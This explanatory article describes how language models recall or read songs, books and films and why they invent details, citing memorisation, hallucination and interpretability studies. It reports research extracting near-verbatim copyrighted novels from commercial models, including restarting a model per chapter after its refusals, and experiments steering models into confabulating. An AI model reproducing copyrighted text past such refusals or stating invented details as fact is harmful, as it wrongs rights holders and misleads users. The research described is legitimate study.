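# Recalling or Reading: How Language Models Handle Songs, Books and Films, and Why They Invent Details

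## What is the difference between recalling a work and reading it in the prompt?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about a song, book or film from two sources. It can use what training left in its weights, which is called recall, or text of the work that somebody has placed in the prompt, which is called in-context reading. Many answers mix the two. When neither source contains the detail in question, the model may invent one and state it in the same confident tone, which is called confabulation.

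A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside that calculation. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe three stages of training. In pre-training, the model gains most of its knowledge by predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses then teaches it to answer requests instead of only continuing text. Finally, reinforcement learning from human feedback shifts its answers towards those that people prefer.

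A model's weights are fixed once training ends. They make some continuations of a text more probable than others, but they don't store the words of a song as a file would. If a text appeared often enough in the training data, the most probable continuation of its first line may well be its second. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce long stretches of a training text word for word, or nearly so. A model may also recall just a plot outline or a character's name, and how much it recalls differs greatly from work to work. Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls all of this parametric memory and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), parametric memory is fragile for time-critical knowledge and for long-tail facts, which few documents mention. Most published songs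 and novels belong to this long tail.

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it replies. The prompt and reply must together fit in the context window, which Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares to a working memory. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the four current Claude models. Anthropic equates that with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a song takes up very little of it. The model turns the text in the window into temporary internal values, called activations, and uses them without changing its weights, as *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains. A new conversation therefore starts without the lyrics that a user pasted into the last one, unless the product saved a note about them and inserts it.

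Users write only part of what the context window contains. A system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or the developer, usually comes before their first message, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that users may not be aware of it. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, possibly without the user's knowledge. When a conversation with Claude nears the limit, the app replaces it with a summary, which Anthropic says may drop details. Someone who pasted in a novel two hundred messages ago may be getting answers from a summary or from recall, while believing that the model still has the full text.

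### One song, three requests

"Take Me Out to the Ball Game" (1908), with words by Jack Norworth and music by Albert Von Tilzer, is a convenient example because the lyrics are out of copyright in the United States and most people know only the chorus. The verses are about Katie Casey, who is mad about baseball. In the first, a young man offers to take her to a show and she asks for a ball game instead. In the second, she tells the umpire he is wrong and gets the crowd singing when the score is two to two. Norworth wrote another version in 1927, with a heroine named Nelly.

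Suppose a user asks a model three times to describe the song and its heroine, in separate conversations with no web search. One request gives only the title, one adds the full 1908 lyrics, and one adds just the opening verse. The table shows where the model could get each claim. Where an entry is "recall", the model is inventing the claim if its weights do not hold the fact.

| Claim in the answer | Title only | Full lyrics pasted in | Opening verse pasted in |
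|---|---|---|---|
| The heroine is Katie Casey | Recall | Reading | Reading |
| She turns down a show | Recall | Reading | Reading |
| She tells the umpire that he is wrong | Recall | Reading | Recall |
| Jack Norworth wrote the words | Recall | Recall | Recall |

A title-only prompt names a work but supplies none of its text. From the title "Take Me Out to the Ball Game", anybody could guess that the song is about baseball and that someone wants to go to a game. For any other details, a model has to rely on its weights. It has a good chance of recalling the chorus, which is widely quoted, but the verses are harder to recall. An answer that names the heroine as Nelly would be correct for the 1927 version and wrong for the 1908 one. If the model said that she catches a foul ball, it would be inventing that detail, and it would state it just as confidently.

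With the full lyrics in the prompt, the user can check every statement about Katie against a line. The user cannot check statements about the song's history this way, because the lyrics do not mention Norworth or that he had never been to a game when he wrote them. A model that volunteers such facts is recalling them, even though the user supplied "the song". A quotation of the chorus could come from either the prompt or the model's weights, and the words would be the same. The two sources can also disagree, for instance if the user has changed Katie's name. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, put false statements about capitals, authors and the like into the prompts of 31 models, and found that whether the answer followed the prompt or the weights depended on the model and heavily on the wording of the question.

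The request with one verse is the easiest to misjudge. The answer's details about the show are right because they come from the pasted text, and this makes its details about the game seem reliable too, though the pasted text does not cover the game. A model with no memory of the rest could also guess from the verse that Katie cheers for the home side, and be more or less correct by luck. The song never gives the result of the game. If the user asks who wins, "the home team" would be a lure, a false answer that fits a work's characters or reputation better than the true one. A careful answer would separate what comes from the pasted verse from what the model offers from memory.

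### Four combinations, and two ways of declining

Requests about a song, book or film differ in whether the model knows the work and whether the prompt includes its text. Here, a model "knows" a work if its weights hold enough information to answer the question, so it can know a song's chorus but not its verses.

| | Text supplied | Text absent |
|---|---|---|
| Work known | Answer from the text; mark any recalled background as such | Answer from recall, with doubt where the memory is thin |
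| Work unknown | Answer from the text alone; point out what it does not cover | Abstain, and ask for the text or offer to search |

A model is most likely to invent details when it cannot recall the work and the prompt does not include the text. Testers can create this situation with a decoy work, which is a title that does not exist or that was released after the model's training data ends. A good response is then abstention, which means declining to answer and giving a lack of knowledge as the reason.

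A copyright refusal can look like a failure to recall, but the model is declining because of a rule, whether or not it remembers the words. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes the rule that Anthropic added for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It bars reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books "in whole or in part", even when a user pastes in lines one at a time and describes them as their own song. After one refusal, Claude is to keep declining reworded versions of the request, though it may describe or analyse the work. OpenAI has a comparable rule on respect for creators, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that its examples are song lyrics and paywalled articles. Counting such refusals as ignorance would underestimate how much a model remembers, and counting them as abstentions would overestimate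 how often it admits that it doesn't know.

The Fable 5.1 rule exempts lyrics and poems first published before 1929, which includes both versions of the baseball song. But the model must judge the date from its own knowledge and decline when unsure. It could therefore refuse a request for an obscure song from 1910 on copyright grounds because it can't recall when the song was published.

### Confabulation or hallucination

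"Hallucination" is the more common word for a model's false statements, and its meaning has broadened. In older work on text generation, it meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text. Huang and colleagues divide current usage into two types. Factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or has no support in it, and their example of an unsupported claim is that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". Faithfulness hallucination includes departures from text that the user supplied, and their example is a summary that puts the source of the Nile in some mountain ranges when the supplied passage puts it in the Great Lakes region. Roughly, bad recall produces factuality errors and bad reading produces faithfulness errors.

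Researchers disagree on whether "I don't know" counts as hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. The separation is essential for questions about songs and films, because when a model is asked about a decoy title, the best answer is "I don't know" and the worst is an invented description.

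In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. Confabulation is the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive, as when a patient with amnesia fills a gap with a plausible story. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for these reasons, though they concede that the word is less evocative and that fewer people understand it. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the term is more considerate of people with mental health disorders, and that healthy people also fictionalise details when they retell a story.

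In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) compare language models to patients who confabulate because both fill gaps with something coherent, but they stress that the mechanisms differ fundamentally. The blogger Beren went too far in calling the patients' behaviour "identical to what LLMs [large language models] do". A patient who confabulates has a memory of past episodes that has failed, and usually believes the story. A language model has no such memory to lose, and it produces false lines through the same next-token prediction that produces true ones. Describing its output as confabulation therefore doesn't imply that the model believes what it wrote or is damaged. de Boer and colleagues also exclude falsehoods that a model picked up from its training data, because the model is then merely misinformed.

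Two technical definitions of "confabulation" conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident answers that stay wrong however the question is reworded, and they use "semantic illusion" when some rewording brings out the truth. If a model correctly names a heroine as Katie on one run and wrongly calls her Susie on the next, the error is a confabulation by the first definition and a semantic illusion by the second. If it answers "Susie" every time, the error is a confabulation only by the second definition. A user with a single answer can't apply either test, which is a reason to keep the broad sense of invented details stated as fact for everyday questions.

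### Dates, settings and second-hand films

A training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends, but coverage thins out before then. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data through July 2025 but that its knowledge was most reliable only through January 2025, so its knowledge of a film released in spring 2025 may be unreliable. A system prompt can supply information from after the cutoff. Willison (2026) quotes one for Claude Opus 5 that describes events of June 2026 and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". An answer about those events is in-context reading, even though the user pasted in nothing.

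Web search has a similar effect because the search tool appends its results to the conversation, where the model can then read them like any other text in the context window. The results may be a review or a fan page rather than the work itself.

Thinking effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic, Claude is more likely to search and check at higher effort, so the setting can change an answer's source as well as its quality.

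In random sampling, the software picks each token by chance, in proportion to adjusted probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable tokens, and at all but the lowest temperatures the same question can get different answers.

The current Claude models accept text and images and return text. A film usually reaches a text model only through its script, reviews and plot summaries, and a recording only through lyrics and articles. When such a model "recalls" a film, it is recalling what people wrote about it. A famous line of dialogue appears in many of these texts, but the colour of a coat in the background of a scene may not appear in any of them unless a reviewer mentioned it.

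## How much of a book, song or film does a model retain from training?

The amount ranges from almost every word to almost nothing, depending on the work and the model. In tests from August and September 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced, reproduced about 95% of George Orwell's *1984* nearly word for word when given only the opening. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the figure was 2%. These percentages measure only wording. A model may correctly describe how a novel ends without being able to quote a paragraph of it, and it may quote a famous line from a book that its developer never used in training.

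### Wording, plot and commentary

A model can retain the wording of a work, the facts of its plot, and what other people wrote about it. Reviews, encyclopedia entries and study guides retell plots, so a model can learn that Winston Smith betrays Julia without training on a copy of *1984*. A correct plot summary is therefore weak evidence that the book itself was in the training data.

It is hard to study a model's retention of wording and facts separately with real novels, because outsiders rarely know how often a sentence or plot point occurred in training. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *FICTIONALQA* by using invented events. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write short premises about made-up people and places, expand each into a structured fact sheet, and turn each sheet into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents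 and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about these documents. For the multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions it couldn't answer without seeing the relevant document.

They then further trained several Llama and Gemma models, which are open-weight models from Meta and Google that anyone can download. About 5% of the training samples were invented documents and the rest were ordinary web text. To test for wording, the researchers checked whether a model could complete a document's last 50 tokens exactly. To test for facts, they used the multiple-choice questions, which a model could answer correctly without reproducing any sentence it had seen.

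The models learned the wording of the fact sheets fastest, with almost no prediction error left on them, yet training on the sheets raised multiple-choice scores on the facts least. Training on the varied documents raised those scores most. If this holds for creative works, a model that saw identical lyrics on hundreds of websites might recite a verse but do badly on questions about the song's story. If many people had retold a novel in their own words, a model might answer questions about its plot well but struggle to quote it.

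The experiment doesn't completely separate the two kinds of memory. Training included only about 66 fact sheets, far fewer than the documents, so each sheet appeared more often, and the researchers did not control for this. Scores also rose on questions about events left out of training, though slightly less than on questions about included events. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from general patterns in the invented material, such as its style, rather than from individual facts.

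### What a score of 0.020 means

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how much wording four commercial models could reproduce. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Apart from that opening, all the text came from the model. They compared the result with the book and calculated a score called near-verbatim recall:

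near-verbatim recall = matched words ÷ words in the book

For *1984*, the calculation is 95,512 ÷ 100,024, or 0.955. For *Beloved*, it is 1,957 ÷ 97,759, or 0.020. The table gives these and four other results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Book | Words in the book | Words generated | Words matched | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,177 | 52,192 | 46,972 | 0.975 |
| *1984* | 100,024 | 99,071 | 95,512 | 0.955 |
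| *The Hobbit* | 95,343 | 167,153 | 66,891 | 0.702 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 99,964 | 105,854 | 32,581 | 0.326 |
| *Beloved* | 97,759 | 101,813 | 1,957 | 0.020 |
| *Catch-22* | 174,344 | 74,597 | 243 | 0.001 |

When asked for *Beloved*, the model generated more words than the novel contains, and less than 2% of them matched the text. The matching rules were deliberately strict, so the other 99,856 words were not necessarily all invented.

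The software looked for runs of identical words in the same order in both texts. It joined runs no more than two words apart and discarded any result shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discarded any with fewer than 100 matching words. An isolated paragraph of 80 words would therefore count as unmatched even if every word was right. A correct passage in the wrong place could also count as unmatched, as could a second copy of a passage that had already matched. Such repeats make up part of the 5,220 unmatched words in the *Gatsby* output. The 99,856 unmatched words for *Beloved* are therefore an upper limit on how much new text the model wrote.

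Ahmed and colleagues found that samples of the unmatched text often reused the book's plot elements, themes and character names, though they did not measure how often. In one sample, GPT-4.1 continues *A Game of Thrones* with a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others in a snowy wood. The characters and situation come from the novel, but the researchers searched the novel for phrases from the sample and confirmed that it was not a copy. A reader without the book would have trouble telling which details in such a scene the model invented.

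A low score can also understate what a model retains. The model continued only from its own output, so one early departure from the book could lead it further away. In a separate test, the researchers restarted GPT-4.1 at the start of each chapter and obtained more of the original text than they had from the first page alone. GPT-4.1's main runs had ended in refusals, typically after the first chapter, so its score of about 4% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is weak evidence of how much it retains from the rest of the book.

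The paper reports two figures for how much of the same novel Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced, 95.8% in the text and 92.3% in the detailed table. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about three quarters of it and Grok 3 about 70%, but neither reproduced even 1% of *Beloved*. Most of these figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the models. They chose most of the 13 books because an earlier study had found that a Llama model had memorised them. Even so, most of their attempts on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the text.

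### Measuring retention without waiting for the text

That earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), covered 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. With open weights, researchers can read the probability that a model assigns to each token of a book's true text without having it generate any text.

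The researchers took a 100-token passage from a book and calculated the probability that the model would follow the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the product would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one memorised continuation.

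Most books had coverage below 2% for the two Llama models whose results the paper plots, but many exceeded 10%. An average across books doesn't show this spread. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but practically all of *1984*. With a stricter cut-off of 1%, its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 91%, compared with 25% for the slightly smaller and older Llama 1 65B. No model exceeded 0.4% for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

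The test supplies 50 tokens of true text before each continuation, so high coverage does not by itself show that a model can recite a book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and recovered a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. They could control how the software chose tokens, which users of commercial models generally cannot do.

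The researchers checked whether a model could reach these probabilities by guessing well. They ran the test on novels published in 2025, after training of the Llama models had ended. For one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages above the threshold were the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data excluded whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could continue the text in only four small areas, which contained widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A model can therefore complete a well-known quotation without having been trained on the book that contains it.

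### Popularity, copies and quotation

Researchers began studying which books a model knows soon after ChatGPT was released. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 571 works of English-language fiction. They took 100 short passages from each work, each containing only one character's name, hid the name, and asked the model to supply it. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right, and always guessing "Mary" would have scored 0.6%.

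GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% of those from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 57% of those from *1984*. Averages by category were much lower:

| Category | GPT-4's average score |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
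| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

To find out why, Chang and colleagues searched for ten-word strings from each book on Google and Bing and in two large collections of training text. They ranked the books by number of search results and by GPT-4's score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlations were between 0.70 and 0.84 for works published before 1928, which were out of copyright in the United States, and between 0.21 and 0.41 for later works. The number of copies online is therefore a much better guide to how well GPT-4 knew old novels than recent ones.

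Text from the later books was widely available online despite copyright. Google searches for strings from the first *Harry Potter* novel returned an average of 3,074 results, compared with 92 for *The Hunger Games*. Many were short extracts on sites such as Goodreads, where readers post favourite quotations, and LitCharts, which publishes study guides. The researchers had picked passages at random, so the extracts online include much more than a few famous lines.

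They suspect that popularity causes both the web copies and the memorisation. A widely read novel appears in more libraries and training collections, more people quote it, and more teachers assign it. Repetition in the training data has a more direct influence. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the best-supported result in research on memorisation is that repeating a text in training makes a model more likely to reproduce it.

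Fame helps a model memorise a work only if it puts the work's text into the training data many times. People can buy millions of copies of a thriller without typing out any of it, and a novel can enter everyday speech through its title alone. This may be why the bestsellers in the 2023 study averaged only 3.3%, and why Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched just 243 words of *Catch-22* and 0.8% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Nobody outside the companies can check this explanation against their training data, and Cooper and colleagues say it is not fully understood why a model memorises some texts and not others. Larger models also memorise more on average, but with a cut-off of 50%, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had slightly higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

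Models also know more about popular books. When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the publication year of a novel from a 250-word passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. One explanation they offer is that the model recognises a passage from, say, *Pride and Prejudice* and recalls a date it learned elsewhere. Popular books also affected answers about other books. When GPT-4 or ChatGPT gave a wrong name, the name was more likely to be associated with books the model had memorised than with books it had not.

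### Songs and films

A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics that had appeared in its output, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). The plaintiff was GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights. Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of extraction with simple prompts and note that the ruling was under appeal. The ruling supports the view that a commercial model retained the words of some songs, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of all songs a model retains, because plaintiffs choose the songs they sue over.

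The percentages for books don't carry over to songs, partly because songs are so short. The chorus of "Take Me Out to the Ball Game" has fewer than 60 words. If a model recited the chorus perfectly but got the verses wrong, its near-verbatim recall would be zero, because the score ignores passages of fewer than 100 matching words. The 50-token test would suit a chorus better, although it uses the opening lines as a prompt. Websites often copy lyrics in full, and Genius, a site known mainly for lyrics, was among the ten most common online sources of the copyrighted book passages in *Speak, Memory*. It is reasonable to expect models to retain hit songs well and obscure ones poorly, but that is an inference from books, and a fluent verse from a model may still be made up.

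The script is a film's nearest equivalent to a book's text, and none of the book studies was designed to measure how much of a script a model retains. Their results are also weak evidence about film adaptations of the same books, because a model that can recite much of *The Hunger Games* has retained Suzanne Collins's sentences, which are not the film's dialogue.

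## Why does a model invent details instead of saying it does not know the work?

Pre-training teaches a model to produce likely text, and the most likely text after a question about a song is an answer. Developers then train the model to say when it lacks the information, with mixed success. Experiments on a few small models suggest that whether a model does this depends partly on whether it internally registers the title as unfamiliar. A model may therefore answer when it recognises a title but retains little else about the work. The tests developers use to compare models may make this worse, because most reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

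### What text prediction leads to

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked ChatGPT and two other models, without web search, for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing. Take a list of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and label a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities sort this list badly must also make errors when it writes:

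error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (right answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The sorting error is the share of statements that get the wrong label. The next term is tiny for most questions. A birthday question, for example, has two acceptable answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pre-training usually keeps it small. If the sorting error for birthdays were 15%, the model would state a wrong birthday close to 30% of the time, or more.

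A model can easily tell true statements from false ones when a pattern separates them. It can learn to recognise misspellings, for example, because most words follow regular spelling patterns. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen the date cannot work it out. The same is true of many details in creative works. A model cannot work out from the title "Take Me Out to the Ball Game" that the song is about a character named Katie Casey.

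For facts like these, the paper predicts that the error rate after pre-training will be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, minus small corrections. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items turn up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had already argued that a model that predicts text well should invent facts even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper adds questions and "I don't know" answers. Its formula for one-off facts assumes a single correct answer in a fixed format, so it can't predict how often a model will invent part of a plot.

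A model could avoid all these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly, and pre-training would correct that. The proof therefore applies to models that have only had pre-training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know".

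### How an unfamiliar title registers inside a model

A model can say "I don't know" at the right times only if its internal state differs between works it knows and works it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this difference in Google's Gemma 2 models. They presented the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

The researchers took 10,895 films, 8,448 songs, 7,904 cities and 7,487 basketball players from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and asked the model to complete short statements about each one. The facts for a song were its artist, album, year and genre, while those for a film included its director, screenwriter, cast and running time. The researchers counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They admit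 that the sorting is imperfect, since a model can guess a genre correctly or know a film but not the facts they asked for.

The next step was to compare the model's internal activity on the two groups. While a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers for every token, and a single number in the list rarely has a meaning that a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns from a much larger dictionary. Its training minimises two things at once:

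loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active patterns

The first term keeps the rewritten list close to the original. The second, weighted by λ, forces the network to use few patterns at a time, so many of the patterns correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a sentiment. These patterns are more commonly called features, but Ferrando and colleagues call them latents. They used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2.

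For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of a known title and of an unknown one. The difference is the separation score:

unknown score = share of unknown titles with the feature active − share of known titles with the feature active

If a feature was active on 80% of unknown titles and 5% of known ones, its unknown score would be the difference, 0.75. The known score subtracts the other way. The researchers calculated both scores separately for films, songs, cities and players, and ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four, so a feature that worked only for films would rank poorly. They also excluded features that were often active on random text. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers of the network.

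In Gemma 2 2B, the version with about two billion weights, the top known feature was active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song title "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each altered title differs from the real one by a single word, so the features were not just reacting to film titles or to the word "submarine", although these examples were hand-picked.

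A broader check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, so the unknown feature should have been active on nearly all of them.

| Model | Songs with the unknown feature active | Songs with the known feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference goes in the expected direction in all three models, but there are many exceptions. In Gemma 2 2B, neither feature was active on at least 41% of the songs. In Gemma 2 9B, the known feature was active on more than a fifth of the songs that the model had never encountered. Ferrando and colleagues note that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway. Songwriters often reuse titles and everyday phrases, so a new song can have a familiar name.

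The researchers also tested whether the features were only tracking how predictable each token was, since the last word of a famous title is easier to predict from the words before it than the last word of an obscure one. They compared the features' activity with the probability of each token in a large sample of web text and found correlations close to zero, at most 0.067. Tokens that activated the unknown feature did tend to be somewhat less predictable, so predictability may still play a small part.

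### Changing the signal changes the answer

A feature can be active on unknown titles without influencing the model's response. Ferrando and colleagues tested for influence by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the model's internal numbers while it processes a question. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions about unknown entities. Without any intervention, the model declined to answer some. When they strengthened the unknown feature, it declined almost all of them, whether they were about songs, films, cities or players. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer produce the unknown pattern, it declined much less often.

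Strengthening the known feature made the model decline to answer only slightly less often, but it had the intended effect in one example. The model first declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player. With the known feature strengthened, it invented an answer.

These interventions were strong, with the added pattern about twice the size of the model's own activity at that point. The unknown feature clearly influences abstention, but its effect did not grow steadily with strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player whose details it couldn't recall. With the feature at a strength of 200, it answered that it had no access to such details, and at 400 it answered that it couldn't find him. At 500, which was within the range used for the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player.

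Part of the effect comes from attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some heads retrieve facts about a title. For example, when the prompt contained the song title "Boombastic", one head promoted words such as "Jamaican" and "reggae". These heads paid less attention to unknown titles than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown feature in Gemma 2 2B reduced their attention even when the title was known. The feature therefore seems to affect both whether the model retrieves facts and whether it abstains.

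The results were weaker in other models. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on many questions about unknown entities, and strengthening the feature that marks an entity as known did not make it abstain less. The direct evidence about why models invent details for unfamiliar works therefore comes mainly from the Gemma models.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models "might have self-knowledge", but the abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?* on the conference website says the findings show that they do. The experiments support only the narrower claim that familiar and unfamiliar names produce different internal activity and that this difference affects whether the model declines to answer. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "yes". Asking a model whether it knows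 a song may therefore be less reliable than examining its internal activity.

### Declining as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of features is active by default and pushes the model towards saying it has too little information. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default, and Claude answers. If it is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, the default stays active and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known entities during the Batkin question, Claude said that he plays chess.

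According to Anthropic, the default can switch off by mistake when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In one case the researchers traced, they asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features far enough, Claude declined to answer.

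A similar error could explain many inventions about creative works. The title of *Catch-22* is an everyday expression, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could barely reproduce the novel's text. Suppose a user asks about a minor scene that the model does not remember. The familiar title activates the known-entity features, which suppress the default. The model then has to answer, and it can draw on what it has retained about the novel's characters, wartime setting and humour. The answer may well sound like Joseph Heller without describing anything he wrote. The model might be less likely to invent details about a completely obscure novel, because the unfamiliar title would leave the default in place.

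This is a conjecture, because the experiments covered only parts of the sequence. Ferrando and colleagues found the familiarity features on film and song titles and steered them to change whether the model declined to answer, but their questions had answers of a few words. Anthropic traced a natural error in full, but that error involved a person's name. Neither study followed a model as it invented a plot or a verse. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

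Ferrando and colleagues also use the word "known" too loosely. They counted a song as known if the model could name its artist and year, even if it had retained none of the lyrics. A signal that detects this kind of familiarity would not help with a question about the second verse.

### Familiar does not mean reliable

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a preprint, gives more support to the distinction between recognising a name and knowing the facts. It tested four Polish models, with between 1.5 and 11 billion weights, on names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The researchers measured how concentrated a model's internal activity was before it produced the first word of an answer. In every model, this measure correctly ranked a random pair of one famous and one invented name at least 95%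 of the time. It did about as well with famous and obscure names, so the models were not merely reacting to odd-looking inventions.

The models nevertheless almost never abstained. In 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented people, the researchers found two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged reply. A model apparently needs further training before it will act on even a clear internal signal of familiarity. Therefore, not all chat models decline by default the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

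Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. The smallest model could separate famous from invented names almost perfectly, but it got none of the questions about the 42 famous athletes fully right. The largest got 19 fully right. Under a more lenient standard, the scores were 6 and 33. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* also tried to use the models' internal activity to separate correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes, but the results were inconsistent. The conjecture about *Catch-22* depends on this gap between recognizing a name and answering correctly, although the researchers checked correctness only for athletes, not for writers or musicians.

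Ferrando and colleagues had found a feature in an older Gemma model that was better suited to this task. It is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activity correctly ranked pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A warning based on this feature would help somewhat but would often be wrong.

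Models also invent more about concepts that are rare in their training data, a pattern that *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built around concepts that don't exist, describes as well established. It also finds that models behave similarly with rare and non-existent concepts, so a model's reply about a little-known song may resemble its reply about a decoy. This fits the Polish results but makes it less certain that obscure titles are safer than half-remembered ones. Whether they are may depend on how well a model's developers have trained it to abstain.

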